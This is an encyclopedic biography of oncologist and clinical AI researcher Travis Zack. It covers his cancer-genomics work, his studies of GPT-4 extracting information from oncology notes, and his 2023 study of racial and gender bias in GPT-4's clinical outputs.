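# Travis Zack: oncologist and clinical AI researcher at UCSF and OpenEvidence

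## From physics to cancer medicine at UCSF

Travis Zack is a cancer physician and computational biologist. He is Chief Medical Officer of OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool of the same name answers medical questions for verified clinicians. He also holds an adjunct post at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where he trained as an oncologist.

Readers outside oncology are most likely to know Zack from OpenEvidence or from a 2023 study of racial and gender bias in GPT-4, of which he was joint first author. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can answer questions and follow instructions. The study dealt largely with clinical vignettes, short written descriptions of real or invented patients used for teaching or testing, and with differential diagnoses, ranked lists of conditions that could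 explain a patient's symptoms.

OpenEvidence also relies on language models, but it uses retrieval-based answering, in which the software first finds relevant documents and a model then writes an answer that cites them. Zack described this process in a May 2026 interview with The ASCO Post, *From Hawaii to Health AI*. Such tools are a type of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or advice for decisions about patients.

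He came to all this by way of physics and cancer genetics.

### Berkeley, Harvard and the Broad Institute

Zack grew up in Lahaina, a small town on Maui, and entered UC Berkeley as a psychology major. He switched to philosophy and then to physics, which he told The ASCO Post was the hardest subject he had studied. The Bakar Institute's *Travis Zack, MD, PhD* lists his degree as a BA in physics and integrative biology. John Clarke, an undergraduate mentor who later shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, looked at Zack's background and suggested biophysics instead of straight physics. Zack says the advice changed his trajectory.

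His first listed publication, from 2009, is a biophysics study of how the mantis shrimp stores elastic energy for its strike. He was not yet considering medicine and wanted to image single molecules, or even single atoms. Coming from a town without a major hospital, he did not know that physicians could spend much of their careers on research.

He began a doctorate in biophysics at Harvard with imaging work of that kind. By his own account, he turned to cancer because his mother had the disease, and her illness made him ask what problem his research was solving. He tried out cancer laboratories and ended up in computational genomics at the Broad Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Many of the people around him there ran research projects and also looked after patients, and he decided he wanted to do both.

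His thesis advisor was Rameen Beroukhim of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, whose laboratory looks for changes in chromosome structure that help tumours grow, according to Harvard Medical School's *Rameen Beroukhim*. In the acknowledgements of his Harvard thesis, *Exploring Cancer's Fractured Genomic Landscape* (2014), Zack recalls knowing "a very small amount of programming" when he joined. He thanks his colleagues Steve Schumacher, for constant help with software, and Deepak Nijhawan, for teaching him laboratory methods as basic as PCR, the standard technique for copying DNA. He also thanks the heads of his doctoral programme for their patience with his "shifting career interest".

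### Counting the damage in 4,934 tumours

The best example of his early research is *Pan-cancer patterns of somatic copy number alteration*, which *Nature Genetics* published in October 2013 with Zack as first author and Beroukhim as last.

A healthy human cell normally carries two copies of each gene. Tumour cells often have more or fewer. As Zack explains in the thesis, some stretches of their DNA disappear completely, while others multiply up to hundreds of times. These losses and gains are called copy number alterations, and they are "somatic" if the cell acquired them during the person's life instead of inheriting them. They affect more of the cancer genome than any other type of somatic change, which makes them important. They are also hard to interpret, because a single alteration can affect many genes, of which perhaps one matters to the tumour.

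Geneticists call the alterations that help a cancer grow "drivers" and the rest "passengers". Because a driver gives the cell an advantage, it should appear in more tumours than expected by chance. Researchers therefore find drivers partly by counting how often each alteration occurs across a large number of tumours.

Zack and his co-authors had 4,934 tumours of 11 cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. For each tumour they had readings at about 1.56 million positions along the genome. The readings were noisy, and one source of error was systematic, because tumour samples also contain healthy cells, which pull the measurements towards normal. If half the cells in a sample are healthy and the cancerous half carries six copies of a gene, the average is only four. The team estimated the share of cancer cells in each sample and corrected for it in 3,847 tumours.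 In the other 1,087 the estimate was ambiguous, so they left it blank.

An algorithm then inferred the simplest series of gains and losses that could have produced the final copy numbers. It identified 202,244 events, with a median of 39 per tumour.

In 37% of the cancers, the whole genome had doubled. These tumours had about twice the rate of other copy number alterations. After a single doubling they carried an average of 3.31 copies of the genome rather than the expected four, so they had evidently lost a good deal of DNA. The team also found 140 regions, half of them gained and half lost, that were altered more often than chance would predict. Of these, 102 contained no known target gene. Other laboratories could search them for new cancer genes, though some of the regions may simply break easily. A 2014 review, *Toward a systematic understanding of cancers*, highlighted the doubling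 and the 140 regions in its summary of the work.

The paper's handling of large, messy data is clearest in its analysis of which alterations occur together. On the first pass, 53% of all pairs of regions showed a positive correlation and none showed a negative one. This happened because some tumours have badly disrupted genomes. Nearly everything is altered in those tumours, so any two regions will seem to go together, whether or not they act in concert.

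The team repeated the test against shuffled data in which each tumour kept its own total amount of damage. Positive correlations fell to under 1% of pairs. Another 7% were now anticorrelated, meaning that a tumour with one alteration tended to lack the other. The team also found 100 cases in which genes in the anticorrelated regions make proteins that physically interact, compared with about 43 expected by chance. That fits the idea that two alterations can do the same job, in which case a tumour needs only one of them.

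Hospital data pose a very similar problem. The sickest patients have more of every test, drug and diagnosis, so a naive count will link things that have only severity in common. Zack's years on the genomic version of this problem left him well placed to notice the clinical one. He shares credit for the solution, since the paper has 18 authors and drew on methods that several of them had built earlier.

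The other half of his thesis was bench work. Zack and his colleagues combined copy number data with a screen of about 11,000 genes in 86 cell lines, looking for "bystander" genes that a tumour had partly lost by accident and could not survive losing further. The strongest candidate was PSMC2, which encodes part of the machinery cells use to break down proteins.

Genomics still accounts for his most noticed work as first author. In November 2026 UCSF's *Travis Zack, MD, PhD* showed 1,127 mentions of the 2013 paper, against 184 for the GPT-4 study, which is a decade younger. (A computer compiles that list, and it makes mistakes. A 2017 paper on algae in the Labrador Sea almost certainly belongs to some other T. Zack.)

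### Medical school, residency and practice

After his doctorate, Zack earned a medical degree through Health Sciences and Technology, a joint programme of MIT and Harvard Medical School. During these years he worked with Eliezer Van Allen at Dana-Farber, who gave him what he calls his first exposure to machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following written rules. Their joint papers from 2016 still concern tumour DNA, and one, in *Nature*, traced how germ-cell tumours evolve and become resistant to chemotherapy.

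According to UCSF Health's *Travis Zack*, Zack earned his MD in 2018, finished a residency in internal medicine at UCSF in 2020, and in 2024 finished a fellowship there in hematology and oncology, the specialty that covers blood diseases and cancer. He also held a fellowship at HemOnc.org, an online reference on cancer drug treatment, according to DOC's *Medical AI*, which announces a conference's 2026 speakers.

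He treats cancers of the digestive system, including colon and rectal cancer, with a focus on pancreatic cancer. The same hospital profile describes his research as using AI to learn from both patients' medical records and the mutations in their tumours. The Bakar profile gives a narrower aim of using records and genomic data to predict how patients will respond to cancer therapy. Both descriptions combine the genetic data of his doctoral field with medical records, which are newer to his work.

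In April 2024 UCSF's *Travis Zack, MD, PhD* listed him as a clinical fellow. He then became an assistant professor, the title on both the Bakar profile and the hospital page that records the end of his fellowship. By May 2026 The ASCO Post was listing him as an assistant adjunct professor, and in July the Department of Medicine's page, also headed *Travis Zack, MD, PhD*, gave the same title. None of the UCSF profiles gives a date for the change. An adjunct post generally lies outside the tenure track, and the new title reflects his move to OpenEvidence as his main job.

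Other pages, including some of UCSF's, give different titles. In November 2026 the university's central profile still listed him as an assistant professor, while UCSF Health's *Travis Zack, MD, PhD* called him an adjunct professor, which would be a more senior rank if taken literally. PMWC, a precision medicine conference that lists him as a speaker for January 2027, also calls him an adjunct professor. The DOC conference used "assistant professor" in its announcement and "assistant adjunct professor" in its speaker biography, *Travis Zack*, in the same year. His title is most likely assistant adjunct professor, since his own department uses it, and the others look like old entries and shorthand.

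### Atul Butte and the medical record

Another mentor Zack names, Atul Butte, is the most relevant to his later work. Butte was a pediatric endocrinologist and computer scientist. UCSF's *Bioinformatics Pioneer Atul Butte Dies at 55* (2025) recounts how he helped create translational bioinformatics, which uses computing to turn biological data into something useful for patients. In one early project, his team compared the genetic "signatures" of 100 diseases with the effects of 164 approved drugs to look for new uses for the drugs. Butte's own doctorate came from a joint Harvard-MIT programme in health sciences and technology.

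Butte moved to UCSF in April 2015 and founded what is now the Bakar Computational Health Sciences Institute, which applies computing to biology and medicine. Under him, it grew from 30 to 90 affiliated faculty members, according to the Bakar Institute (2025). He was also chief data scientist for the University of California's health system. He died of cancer on 13 June 2025, aged 55.

Much of what Butte built at UCSF concerned the electronic health record, a hospital's digital file on a patient, made up of coded fields (such as laboratory values) and free text. His institute started Information Commons, a platform that lets UCSF researchers study records stripped of identifying details. He also oversaw a larger data warehouse that does the same across the university's ten campuses and six medical centres. Like the data Zack had worked with before, these records were a very large collection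 of imperfect measurements that other people had made for other purposes.

Zack says he worked with Butte in medical school and again at UCSF. The earliest joint publication in Zack's UCSF profile is a county-by-county tracker of COVID-19 from 2020, and Butte also coauthored many of his later papers on language models and patient records. Zack credits Butte with fostering his interest in machine learning and in real-world data, which comes from ordinary care rather than clinical trials, and with the idea that research can end in a product that improves care. Butte thought working with industry was the best way to get academic discoveries to patients, and he opened his talks with a slide full of the logos of companies he worked with. His example may have helped Zack see a company as a reasonable place to do medicine.

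Researchers have long been able to extract coded data, such as blood counts and billing codes, from medical records with relative ease. But much of what an oncologist wants to know is in the clinical note, the free text in which a clinician records a patient's history, findings and plan. A detail such as nausea after chemotherapy may appear only there. Turning free text into structured facts, such as a tumour's stage or the date a drug was started, is called information extraction. It used to require paying experts to label many notes by hand, then training a separate model for each question. Large language models offered a way to avoid that labour because they can work zero-shot, which means they can follow instructions for a task without being given labelled examples.

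## Teaching language models to read cancer records

Zack came to clinical text in stages and was working on it before GPT-4 existed. In 2020, he helped Butte's group build CovidCounties, a COVID-19 tracker. A tracker like that uses numerical case counts rather than the written text of clinical notes.

In 2022 Zack was first author of *A Clinical Reasoning-Encoded Case Library Developed through Natural Language Processing*. Natural language processing, or software that handles human language, includes methods much older than LLMs. The library was meant to teach clinical reasoning, which is how a doctor gets from a patient's story to a diagnosis. His co-authors included Gurpreet Dhaliwal and Julian Hong, who has since become head of AI at UCSF's cancer centre.

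Zack next worked on a disease closer to his own specialty: fibrolamellar carcinoma, a rare liver cancer that mostly affects teenagers and young adults. In a 2023 paper, he and his colleagues used "tiered computational analysis of clinical data" to work out how often it occurs and what complications it brings. A tiered search generally starts with a broad, simple filter and then checks the remaining records more closely. Rare diseases need this second check because even a low error rate can produce mostly false hits. If one patient in 10,000 has the disease and a search wrongly flags one in 1,000, the false hits will outnumber the real ones by about ten to one.

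Two of his 2024 papers on UCSF's publication list go beyond reading tumour records. One examines themes in social workers' notes. The other, written with Jeremy Warner, introduces a score for the relevance of systemic cancer treatments, which are drugs that act throughout the body.

### Forty notes, 254 hours

By 2023 GPT-4 looked capable of reading clinical notes without special training, but this was hard to check because no public collection of cancer notes came with detailed correct answers marked. Sushil, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) set out to supply one in *CORAL*. Madhumita Sushil, a researcher at the Bakar Institute, was first author. Zack and Butte were joint last authors, a position that in medical papers usually goes to the people who supervised the work, although Zack was still a clinical fellow. The journal *NEJM AI* published the study in March 2024, according to the UCSF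 Bakar Institute's *Expert-Curated Oncology Reports to Advance Language Model Inference* (2024).

The team took 20 breast cancer notes and 20 pancreatic cancer notes from Information Commons, choosing these diseases because they differ so much. Breast cancer is often curable, and its treatment depends heavily on genetic tests and biomarkers, which are measurable features of a tumour such as its hormone receptors. Pancreatic cancer has a high death rate and is treated with very toxic chemotherapy. The software that removes identifying details from the records had mistakenly deleted some gene symbols, trial names and cancer stages, so the team restored them by hand.

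The annotation scheme had three layers. Annotators marked entities, which are phrases of a particular type, such as a drug, a symptom or a scan. They gave the entities attributes, for example to record that a note rules out a symptom. They then marked relations between entities, such as a drug and the side effect it caused. The scheme included 59 types of entity, 23 attributes and 26 relations.

Two oncology fellows and a student spent 138 hours marking 9,028 entities, 9,986 attributes and 5,312 relations, and a reviewer spent another 116 hours looking for mistakes. The total was more than six hours per note, which helps explain why nobody had done this before.

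Take an invented sentence from a pancreatic cancer note: "Started FOLFIRINOX 3 March, stopped 14 April for numbness in both feet; may try gemcitabine next." Both are chemotherapy treatments. CORAL's questions about medication call for roughly these answers:

| Drug | Started | Ended | Status | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLFIRINOX | 3 March | 14 April | Stopped early | Numbness in both feet |
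| Gemcitabine | – | – | Possible future treatment | None mentioned |

A keyword search would find both drugs and the numbness, but it would not show that the patient has taken only one of the drugs, or that they stopped it because of the numbness. Those links are the difficult part, and a model can get them wrong even if it copies every word correctly.

Sushil and her colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and the openly available FLAN-UL2. They used all three zero-shot, though the prompts showed what format to use.

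Free text is hard to score because the same answer can be written in many ways. Suppose the expert wrote "numbness in both feet" and the model wrote "numbness in feet". ROUGE-1 measures the share of the expert's words that the model recovered, here three out of four, or 0.75. BLEU-4 instead measures how much of the model's answer appears in the expert's, counting runs of up to four words as well as single words, and penalises answers that are too short. Exact match gives no credit because the two phrases differ. The exact-match F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that match perfectly with the share of the expert's answers that the model found.

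| Model | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 | Exact-match F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The exact-match scoring in the last column is stricter than necessary because it counts "ER+" and "ER positive" as different answers. GPT-4 scored highest on tumour grade (0.91), where answers are short and standard, and lowest on procedures (0.33).

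An independent oncologist then spent nearly 90 hours checking GPT-4's answers for half the notes and judged 68% of them correct. In 22% of cases, GPT-4 gave information that was in the note but did not answer the question. It answered "unknown" when the information was there in 6%, and made something up in only 1%. A reviewer who checked only whether an answer appeared somewhere in the note would have missed most of the errors.

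Accuracy also varied widely by question. In the ten breast cancer notes that the oncologist checked, GPT-4 got the date of the first cancer diagnosis right 88% of the time, but biomarkers only 51%. Its descriptions of tumour type were fully correct in 25% of cases, and most of the others left something out.

Sushil and colleagues concluded that this might not be good enough for direct use in the clinic. They found no significant differences in performance by gender or race, but they had only 40 patients, eight of them Black, and said the sample might be too small. The GPT-4 bias study examined differences by gender and race directly. Researchers who sign a data-use agreement can now get the notes from PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data. The entry there, *CORAL* (Sushil, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024), also includes another 200 notes with GPT-4's answers but no expert annotation.

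### GPT-4 against trained classifiers

CORAL compared language models with each other but left open whether GPT-4 was better than the older method of training a smaller model on labelled examples. *A comparative study of large language model-based zero-shot inference* (Sushil, Zack and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 769 breast cancer pathology reports, in which pathologists describe a patient's tissue. Zack shared first authorship with Sushil and Divneet Mandair, a UCSF physician who had also worked on CORAL. The study appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*.

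The team asked 12 questions about each report, each with a fixed set of answers. The questions covered details such as the tumour's grade, the number of lymph nodes involved and the margins, or how close the cancer came to the edge of the tissue the surgeon removed. If a report described two tumours of different grades, the annotators recorded the worse grade. The team used 570 reports for training, 99 for tuning and 100 for the final test.

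Three models learned from the labelled reports. The simplest was a random forest, which uses words and short phrases but ignores their order. The second was an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes words in sequence. The third, UCSF-BERT, had already been trained on 75 million UCSF notes, but it could process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, too few for the median report of 560 words. GPT-4 was given no training reports and answered all 12 questions from a single prompt.

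The team scored the models by macro F1, which calculates a score for each possible answer and then averages the scores, so that rare answers count as much as common ones. This was sensible because "Unknown" was the most common answer to eight of the 12 questions, and a model that always gave it could have done quite well on a simpler measure.

GPT-4 averaged 0.86, the LSTM about 0.75, the random forest 0.59 and UCSF-BERT 0.56. Among the other zero-shot models, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.55, and two open models, Starling and ClinicalCamel, averaged 0.36 and 0.34.

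GPT-4 was significantly better than the LSTM on only one of the 12 questions, margin status, for which some answers had very few training examples. On the other 11, the difference could have been due to chance. The random forest did well on questions that keywords could settle, such as biomarker status.

The two leading models also failed in different ways. The LSTM had trouble with wording that was not in its training data. Given "No tumor in 10 lymph nodes (0/10)", it answered "unknown". GPT-4 handled unfamiliar phrasing better but made mistakes with numbers and context. One report gave five margins, the narrowest 0.1 cm (1 mm), and GPT-4 put the result at 2 mm or more. In another case, it took a tumour grade from the patient's history and reported it as the current finding.

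A hospital using GPT-4 could skip labelling the 570 training reports, but it would still need something like the 100 test reports to catch errors such as the ones GPT-4 made on margins. Sushil and colleagues found that a simpler model with enough labelled examples could do a comparable job where privacy rules or computing limits rule out a model like GPT-4.

Zack was also second author of a 2024 study in *JAMA Network Open* that used an LLM to assess the clinical acuity of adults in the emergency department, or how urgently they needed care. Christopher Williams led the study, and Butte was last author. Assessing acuity requires a judgement about the whole patient, whereas most of the pathology questions could be answered directly from the text.

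### Since GPT-4

All these scores are out of date. CORAL used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations behind current models. Zack's group had moved on by January 2025, when the UCSF Bakar Institute noted a paper by Hong, Zack, Butte and others that compared how well proprietary and open models detect pancreatic disease, its location and its response to treatment.

Open models seem to have improved the most. Scientific Frontline's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports* (2026) describes a Northwestern Medicine study of six models from Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral AI. Several consistently wrote more complete summaries than physicians, especially of the molecular and genetic findings that guide treatment. Genomic tests were among GPT-4's weak points in CORAL. The new result does not directly replace the 2023 accuracy figures, because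 a complete summary can still contain errors.

Other groups now use extraction as a routine research tool. UCSF Urology (2026) reports high accuracy and low variability in a feasibility study co-authored by Anobel Odisho, whose team wants a system that researchers can reuse for many questions. Extraction has also grown in scale. UC San Diego Today's *Artificial intelligence predicts colorectal cancer risk in ulcerative colitis patients* describes an automated search through the records of 55,000 patients in the Veterans Affairs health system. The models accurately identified risk factors such as the size of a precancerous lesion. At CORAL's rate of six hours a note, reading one note per patient would take more than 300,000 hours.

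### From two hours to 15 minutes

The best-known claim about Zack's work on records is that a 2024 UCSF study cut the time oncologists spent reviewing patient records from more than two hours to as little as 15 minutes. The claim appears in DOC's speaker announcement, which names neither the paper nor the product.

The product was Cancer Copilot, made by the company Color Health. Gamble's (2025) *UCSF Unveils AI System to Revolutionize Oncology Care and Decision-Making*, which summarizes a Healthcare IT News article, credits both UCSF and Color with the system. Earlier coverage more clearly identified Color as the maker. Healthcare IT News' *Color Health uses OpenAI to develop cancer screening copilot for doctors* describes UCSF as testing Color's tool on past patients' charts. OpenAI's customer page, *Color Health*, says GPT-4o was at the core of the tool and that a "targeted rollout" would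 follow the test.

*Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, February 2025) describes the system and reports the test results. Cancer Copilot is a clinical decision support system that works out which tests a newly diagnosed patient still needs before treatment can begin. A language model first converts treatment guidelines into questions and logical rules, which experts check. A model then answers each question "yes", "no" or "unknown" from the patient's record and cites the sentences that support the answer. Ordinary code applies the rules to these answers. A clinician can correct the answers and the final list of tests.

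UCSF supplied de-identified records of 50 breast cancer and 50 colon cancer patients. Color ran each case twice, once with the records up to diagnosis and once with everything up to the start of treatment. A primary care physician who worked for Color reviewed the output. The median times for the two review steps add up to 4.4 minutes for colon cancer and 7.3 minutes for breast cancer.

The software may well save a lot of time, but the study did not measure how much, because nobody timed the same work without it. The paper compares its figures with "the hours anecdotally shared by physicians and their teams", and its results section contains neither the two-hour figure nor the 15-minute one. Color Health's *AI for Cancer Care* gives a different version, in which a task of about two hours is reduced to about ten minutes. The popular claim also describes oncologists reviewing records, whereas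 in the study one primary care physician checked a list of missing tests.

The accuracy figures are the shares of the system's output that the physician left unchanged, which were 97.9% of the 12,532 extracted answers and 95.5% of the 2,971 suggested tests. Some of the unchanged answers may still have been wrong. Each breast cancer case had about 89 answers to review, and the physician spent a median of 5.2 minutes on them, or roughly three and a half seconds per answer. At that pace, the physician could notice odd answers but could not check the record very often. More than a third of the mistakes the physician caught in the extracted answers involved dates, and in one case the system answered that a 56-year-old was not under 65.

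DOC also quotes Zack as saying that flagging missing tests meant "patients progressed to treatment in a timelier manner". The study could not have shown this, because it used old records and the software played no part in the patients' care.

Zack co-authored the paper, which does not specify his contribution. The five people listed as equal contributors and the contacts for correspondence all worked for Color. He was also second author, after Mandair, of a conference abstract about an LLM system for the same purpose, *Augmenting clinician workflow to enable delivery of guideline concordant cancer care*. In its disclosures, eight of the 11 authors reported a job or leadership role at Color. Zack reported no ties to Color but listed stock in OpenEvidence and an advisory role there. In the CORAL paper, he had reported no financial interests.

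## The 2023 study of racial and gender bias in GPT-4

Zack's 2022 case library used written cases to teach clinical reasoning. A year later, GPT-4 could write such cases and diagnose the patients in them, and several makers of health record systems were about to add it to their products. *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4's output changed with the patient's race or gender. The team searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, on 10 July 2023 and found 68 publications on GPT-4, none of which had tried to measure bias.

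Four of the paper's 12 authors designed the experiments, wrote the software, analysed the results and drafted the text: Zack, Eric Lehman of MIT, Mirac Suzgun of Stanford, and Emily Alsentzer, then a postdoctoral researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Zack and Lehman share first authorship, and Alsentzer was senior author. The contribution statement lists the same tasks for all four, so Zack's own share is hard to determine.

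Butte raised the money for the GPT-4 runs. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, a lung and critical care physician at the Brigham, supplied the cases from NEJM Healer, a program medical trainees use to practise diagnosis. He also worked for the medical society that owns the program. The paper does not explain how the team formed, though all four main contributors declared ties to Xyla, a company connected with OpenEvidence.

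Managed Healthcare Executive's *GPT-4 Carries Risk of Re-Enforcing Bias, Stereotypes, Study Finds* (2024) said that UCSF led the team and that Lehman was also at UCSF, while a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital credited the study to the hospital's own investigators.

### Preprint, publication and correction

The team posted the study as a preprint, before peer review, on 17 July 2023. A week later, Advisory Board's *'Really, really concerning': Experts sound alarm on AI medical biases* (2023) summarised it for health care managers. The headline quotes Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who was not an author. He pointed out that medical students were already learning from GPT-4, and asked how they would second-guess a model that had helped train them.

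*The Lancet Digital Health* published the paper that December and included it in its January 2024 issue. Medical Xpress covered the study on December 18 in *Study assesses GPT-4's potential to perpetuate racial, gender biases* (2023).

Some of the numbers changed between the preprint and the journal version. Black women made up 98% of the fictional patients GPT-4 generated with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, according to Advisory Board's account of the preprint, and 81% in the journal version.

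On 19 June 2024 the journal posted a corrected version that does not list the changes. The correction probably did not affect the main results, because the hospital's press release from the original publication has the same figures as the corrected paper for sarcoidosis (81%), for diagnosis (37% of cases) and for judgements of patients (23% of questions).

### Inventing patients

In the first of four tests, the team asked GPT-4 to invent patients for each of 18 diseases. Some of the diseases were about equally common in all groups, and others had real or supposed links to race, gender or poverty. The team wrote ten differently worded prompts per disease and ran each one 100 times, producing 1,000 clinical vignettes per disease. They then compared the invented patients with published figures on who has each disease in the United States.

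The demographics of GPT-4's patients did not match those of real patients for any of the 18 diseases, except on gender for prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients, 966 were Black, 835 were women and 810 were both. Black people and women have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 exaggerated the difference. Similarly, where it specified a gender, 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of its multiple sclerosis patients were women. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women at similar rates, it wrote mostly about men. It generally included too few Hispanic and Asian patients, except for hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it included too many.

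Part of this may come from asking for one patient at a time. Suppose 60% of people with a disease are women. A model that writes the most typical case every time will produce only women, even if its training data had the correct proportion. That does little harm to a lecturer who needs one example, but it matters more to a lecturer who needs 50, or to a developer who trains another model on invented records, a use that worried Zack and his colleagues.

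Two changes to the prompt failed to fix the problem. Telling GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group made little difference, and telling it to avoid bias made it overrepresent women and Black patients for every disease. When the prompt named Canada or Norway, GPT-4 wrote about more White patients for most diseases, although Canada is more diverse than the United States by the measure the paper cites.

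### Ranking diagnoses

For the second test, the team took 19 NEJM Healer cases, nine from outpatient clinics and ten from emergency departments. An instructor had reduced each case to a summary of one or two sentences and ranked the diagnoses a good trainee should list. The team picked cases where this list should not depend on the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, which ruled out lower abdominal pain, for example. They gave GPT-4 each summary, varying only the patient's gender (male or female) and race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White), and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. They ran each prompt 25 times.

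Changing the patient's race, ethnicity or gender significantly affected where GPT-4 ranked the expert's top diagnosis in seven of the 19 cases. Race or ethnicity affected the ranking in six cases and gender in four, including three cases where both did.

The clearest example was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever). GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first every time for White patients, but only for 42 of 50 Black men, 32 of 50 Hispanic men and 32 of 50 Asian men. In the remaining cases, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

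A better-known example is much weaker. In a case of shortness of breath caused by a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety disorder higher for women than for men. The finding drew attention because doctors sometimes mistake serious illness in women for anxiety. But the disorder's average rank was 7.5 for women and 8.6 for men on a list of ten, while GPT-4 ranked pulmonary embolism first practically every time, for an average of 1.0. The result shows that the model had learned to associate women with anxiety, but in this case the association would hardly have changed anyone's care.

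### Scans and stress tests

The team also asked GPT-4 to suggest the next tests and treatments for the same 19 cases. They counted how often it recommended advanced imaging (a CT scan, an MRI or an abdominal ultrasound) and how often it recommended a specialist.

| Patient's race or ethnicity | Advanced imaging | Specialist referral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 24% |
| Asian | 42% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 41% | 19% |
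| Black | 34% | 20% |

The paper reports that GPT-4 recommended imaging "9% less frequently" for Black patients than for White patients. This is a difference of nine percentage points, and in relative terms Black patients got about a fifth fewer imaging recommendations. The differences in referrals could have been due to chance.

GPT-4 produced different plans for patients who differed only in race, but the study did not establish how many of the 19 patients needed a scan. The percentages therefore don't show whether GPT-4 recommended too few scans for Black patients or too many for everyone else.

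For heart disease, the team used a vignette from an earlier study of bias among cardiologists. GPT-4 rated the importance of two tests from 1 to 10, and the team counted 8 or above as high. GPT-4 rated a stress test, which checks the heart during exertion, as highly important for 58% of 200 women and 71% of 200 men. It never rated angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, as highly important, but its average score was slightly higher for men (5.29) than for women (5.02).

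The cardiologists had rated angiography as more useful for men but showed no significant gender difference on stress tests. GPT-4 also favoured men, but its pattern of bias differed from theirs.

### Judging honesty and pain

The last test examined GPT-4's assessments of patients. The team adapted eight vignettes that other researchers had written to measure unconscious bias in nurses. Each came with three questions or statements, such as "This patient is exaggerating their level of pain". The team ran each question or statement 25 times for each of eight combinations of race and gender, for a total of 4,800 queries. GPT-4 scored most of the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

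GPT-4's scores differed significantly between groups on five of the 22 statements that used this scale. Several of the differences do not follow the expected stereotypes. GPT-4 gave White men the highest average score for exaggerating pain, 3.84. Black men averaged 2.76 and Black women 2.24, with the Asian and Hispanic averages in between. The usual concern in American medicine is instead that clinicians take Black patients' pain less seriously.

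GPT-4 was more inclined to agree that a patient was abusing Percocet, an opioid painkiller, if the patient was a Black man (2.80) than if the patient was a woman of any group (2.20 to 2.36). A score of 3 is neutral, so on average it leaned towards disagreeing even for Black men. The paper reports no significant difference between Black men and other men. On another vignette, GPT-4 was more inclined to agree that a woman's family was hiding her alcohol abuse if she was Hispanic than if she was Asian.

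In a comment published with the paper, Janna Hastings of the University of Zurich questioned whether anyone should use the technology for such judgements at all. Managed Healthcare Executive quotes her as saying such use might be "altogether inappropriate" at that stage of development.

### How far the evidence goes

GPT-4 did not do consistently worse for any one group, so Zack and his colleagues warned that an average over many cases can hide bias in individual ones. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was erratic and any irrelevant detail might have shifted its answers. The paper does not report a control test with a neutral detail, such as the patient's home town, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The sore-throat case looks more like stereotyping, because GPT-4 erred towards a sexually transmitted disease for all three groups of minority men. The pain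 scores fit that explanation less well.

Some infections are more common in some racial groups, and a doctor may reasonably take that into account. Zack and his colleagues replied that GPT-4 did not consistently rank the correct disease higher for the groups in which it is more common, so it was not making sensible use of prevalence. This is a fair reply for the correct diagnosis, but it does not cover the wrong diagnoses that moved up the list, such as gonorrhoea. They also acknowledged that experts might vary their lists by group, and they left open how much weight a model should give to race. Prevalence is a less convincing explanation for the imaging gap, which covers 19 cases with many different diseases.

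Zack and his colleagues used vignettes instead of real patients so that they could change one thing at a time. Two real patients of different races will also differ in age, history, insurance and much else. But race and gender stand out more in a summary of one or two sentences than in a real record, which might run to many pages. The researchers called for further tests on clinical notes, and expected less bias when a model summarises information than when it produces a diagnosis. CORAL had used real notes, but from too few patients to settle the question.

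The study used a small number of prompts, although the authors tried ten wordings in the first test and repeated runs throughout. They also varied the setting that controls how random GPT-4's answers are, with little effect. They conceded that they had not properly explored prompts that make a model reason step by step, which can improve its answers but may also increase bias.

Asking about the same heart patient 400 times shows very precisely how GPT-4 handles that vignette, but not much about how it would handle others. The paper's small p-values are therefore good evidence that GPT-4 treated these particular cases differently, and weaker evidence about the size of the gap across medicine.

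### Other tests of GPT-4 and its successors

Another 2023 study of GPT-4, *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, was much more reassuring. Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to diagnose the patients in 45 typical vignettes and choose a triage level for each (emergency, non-emergency or self-care). When the vignettes included a race or ethnicity, GPT-4 diagnosed all 45 patients correctly in every group. It chose the right triage level for 30 of the 45 when the patients were White or Asian and for 28 when they were Black or Hispanic, a difference well within chance.

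Differences in method could explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Ito and colleagues used cases that were easy for GPT-4, which left little room for its accuracy to differ between patient groups. They also scored only whether the main diagnosis was right, so they could not have detected changes lower down the list. Zack's team deliberately chose harder cases and looked at the whole ranking.

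The triage results had more room to vary, but were too few to rule out a moderate bias. GPT-4 chose the right level for 11 of the 15 emergencies when the patient was Black, 12 when the patient was White, and all 15 when the patient was Asian or Hispanic. Some of that difference is probably random, because when the researchers repeated the original questions without race, GPT-4 gave the same triage level all three times for only 36 of the 45 cases. Ito and colleagues acknowledged that a small bias might exist.

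Other groups have also had mixed results. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias, several of which found little or none.

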